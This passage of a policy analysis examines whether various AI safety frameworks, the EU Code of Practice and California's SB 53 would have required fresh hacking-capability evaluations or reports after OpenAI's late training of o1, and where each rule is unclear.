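
Most of these rules did not exist when OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the other companies' policies never applied to OpenAI. But o1's last stage of training is a good test case, because OpenAI described the purpose of that stage but did not publish how much it changed the hacking scores.

| Rule | Would the late training have required new tests? | What is unclear |
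|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Probably not on the basis of computing power | Whether the tests for launch had to use the launch weights |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes, if the gain was unexpectedly significant | How OpenAI would know without testing |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Probably not, if the training was far below a fourfold increase | How much improvement to forecast |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Yes, if the gain was material | Whether the rule covers changes made before launch |
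| EU Code | A full assessment would be due before launch | How far it could rely on the earlier checkpoint |
| SB 53 | The law requires a report, not particular tests | How closely the tested version must match the release |

OpenAI's 2025 rule is circular in this case. It calls for a full assessment only after an unexpected rise in the model's hacking skill, but the company would need to test the model to learn of such a rise. A quick rerun of the automated hacking challenges would solve this problem. OpenAI could also argue that the clause on incremental updates applies only to models already in use. o1 would then count as a new model and need an assessment, but it would still be unclear whether the near-final checkpoint was close enough to the released model.

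Anthropic's 2024 policy would call for a forecast, and OpenAI had useful evidence for one. o1-preview had improved considerably late in training, and OpenAI knew it was fixing a weakness that had lowered o1's scores. A forecast of no improvement would have been hard to justify, but the policy did not specify how large a forecast gain should lead to another test.

The answer would have been clearer under the EU Code if OpenAI had wanted to treat o1 as similarly safe to o1-preview. Because o1-preview was on the market before the Code, it could have served as the reference model. The near-final o1 scored lower than o1-preview at all three levels of OpenAI's hacking challenges, which would seem to satisfy the benchmark condition if the released model had been the one tested. However, an early o1 had beaten o1-preview in the tests by US AISI and UK AISI. OpenAI also knew that it had improved instruction-following,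 so it would have had difficulty meeting the condition on known differences for hacking.

The near-final checkpoint would have been a doubtful reference model, because OpenAI never put it on the market and it would not have had a completed Model Report. OpenAI could still have used the checkpoint's results as evidence in o1's full assessment, but it would have had to explain why they applied to o1, which is the carry-over argument again.

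Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to publish a report for the 5 December release because o1 was a new model, assuming its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual number. It is less clear whether the 17 December version would have required a report. It had the same name but more post-training, and it scored eight points higher than the near-final checkpoint on a software test. Whether it counted as "substantially modified" would have depended on the criteria in OpenAI's own framework. Under the EU Code, the same update would have required a new Model Report before release only if it materially undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risks. The higher software score alone would not be enough to decide that, but it would have been a good reason to rerun the hacking tests.
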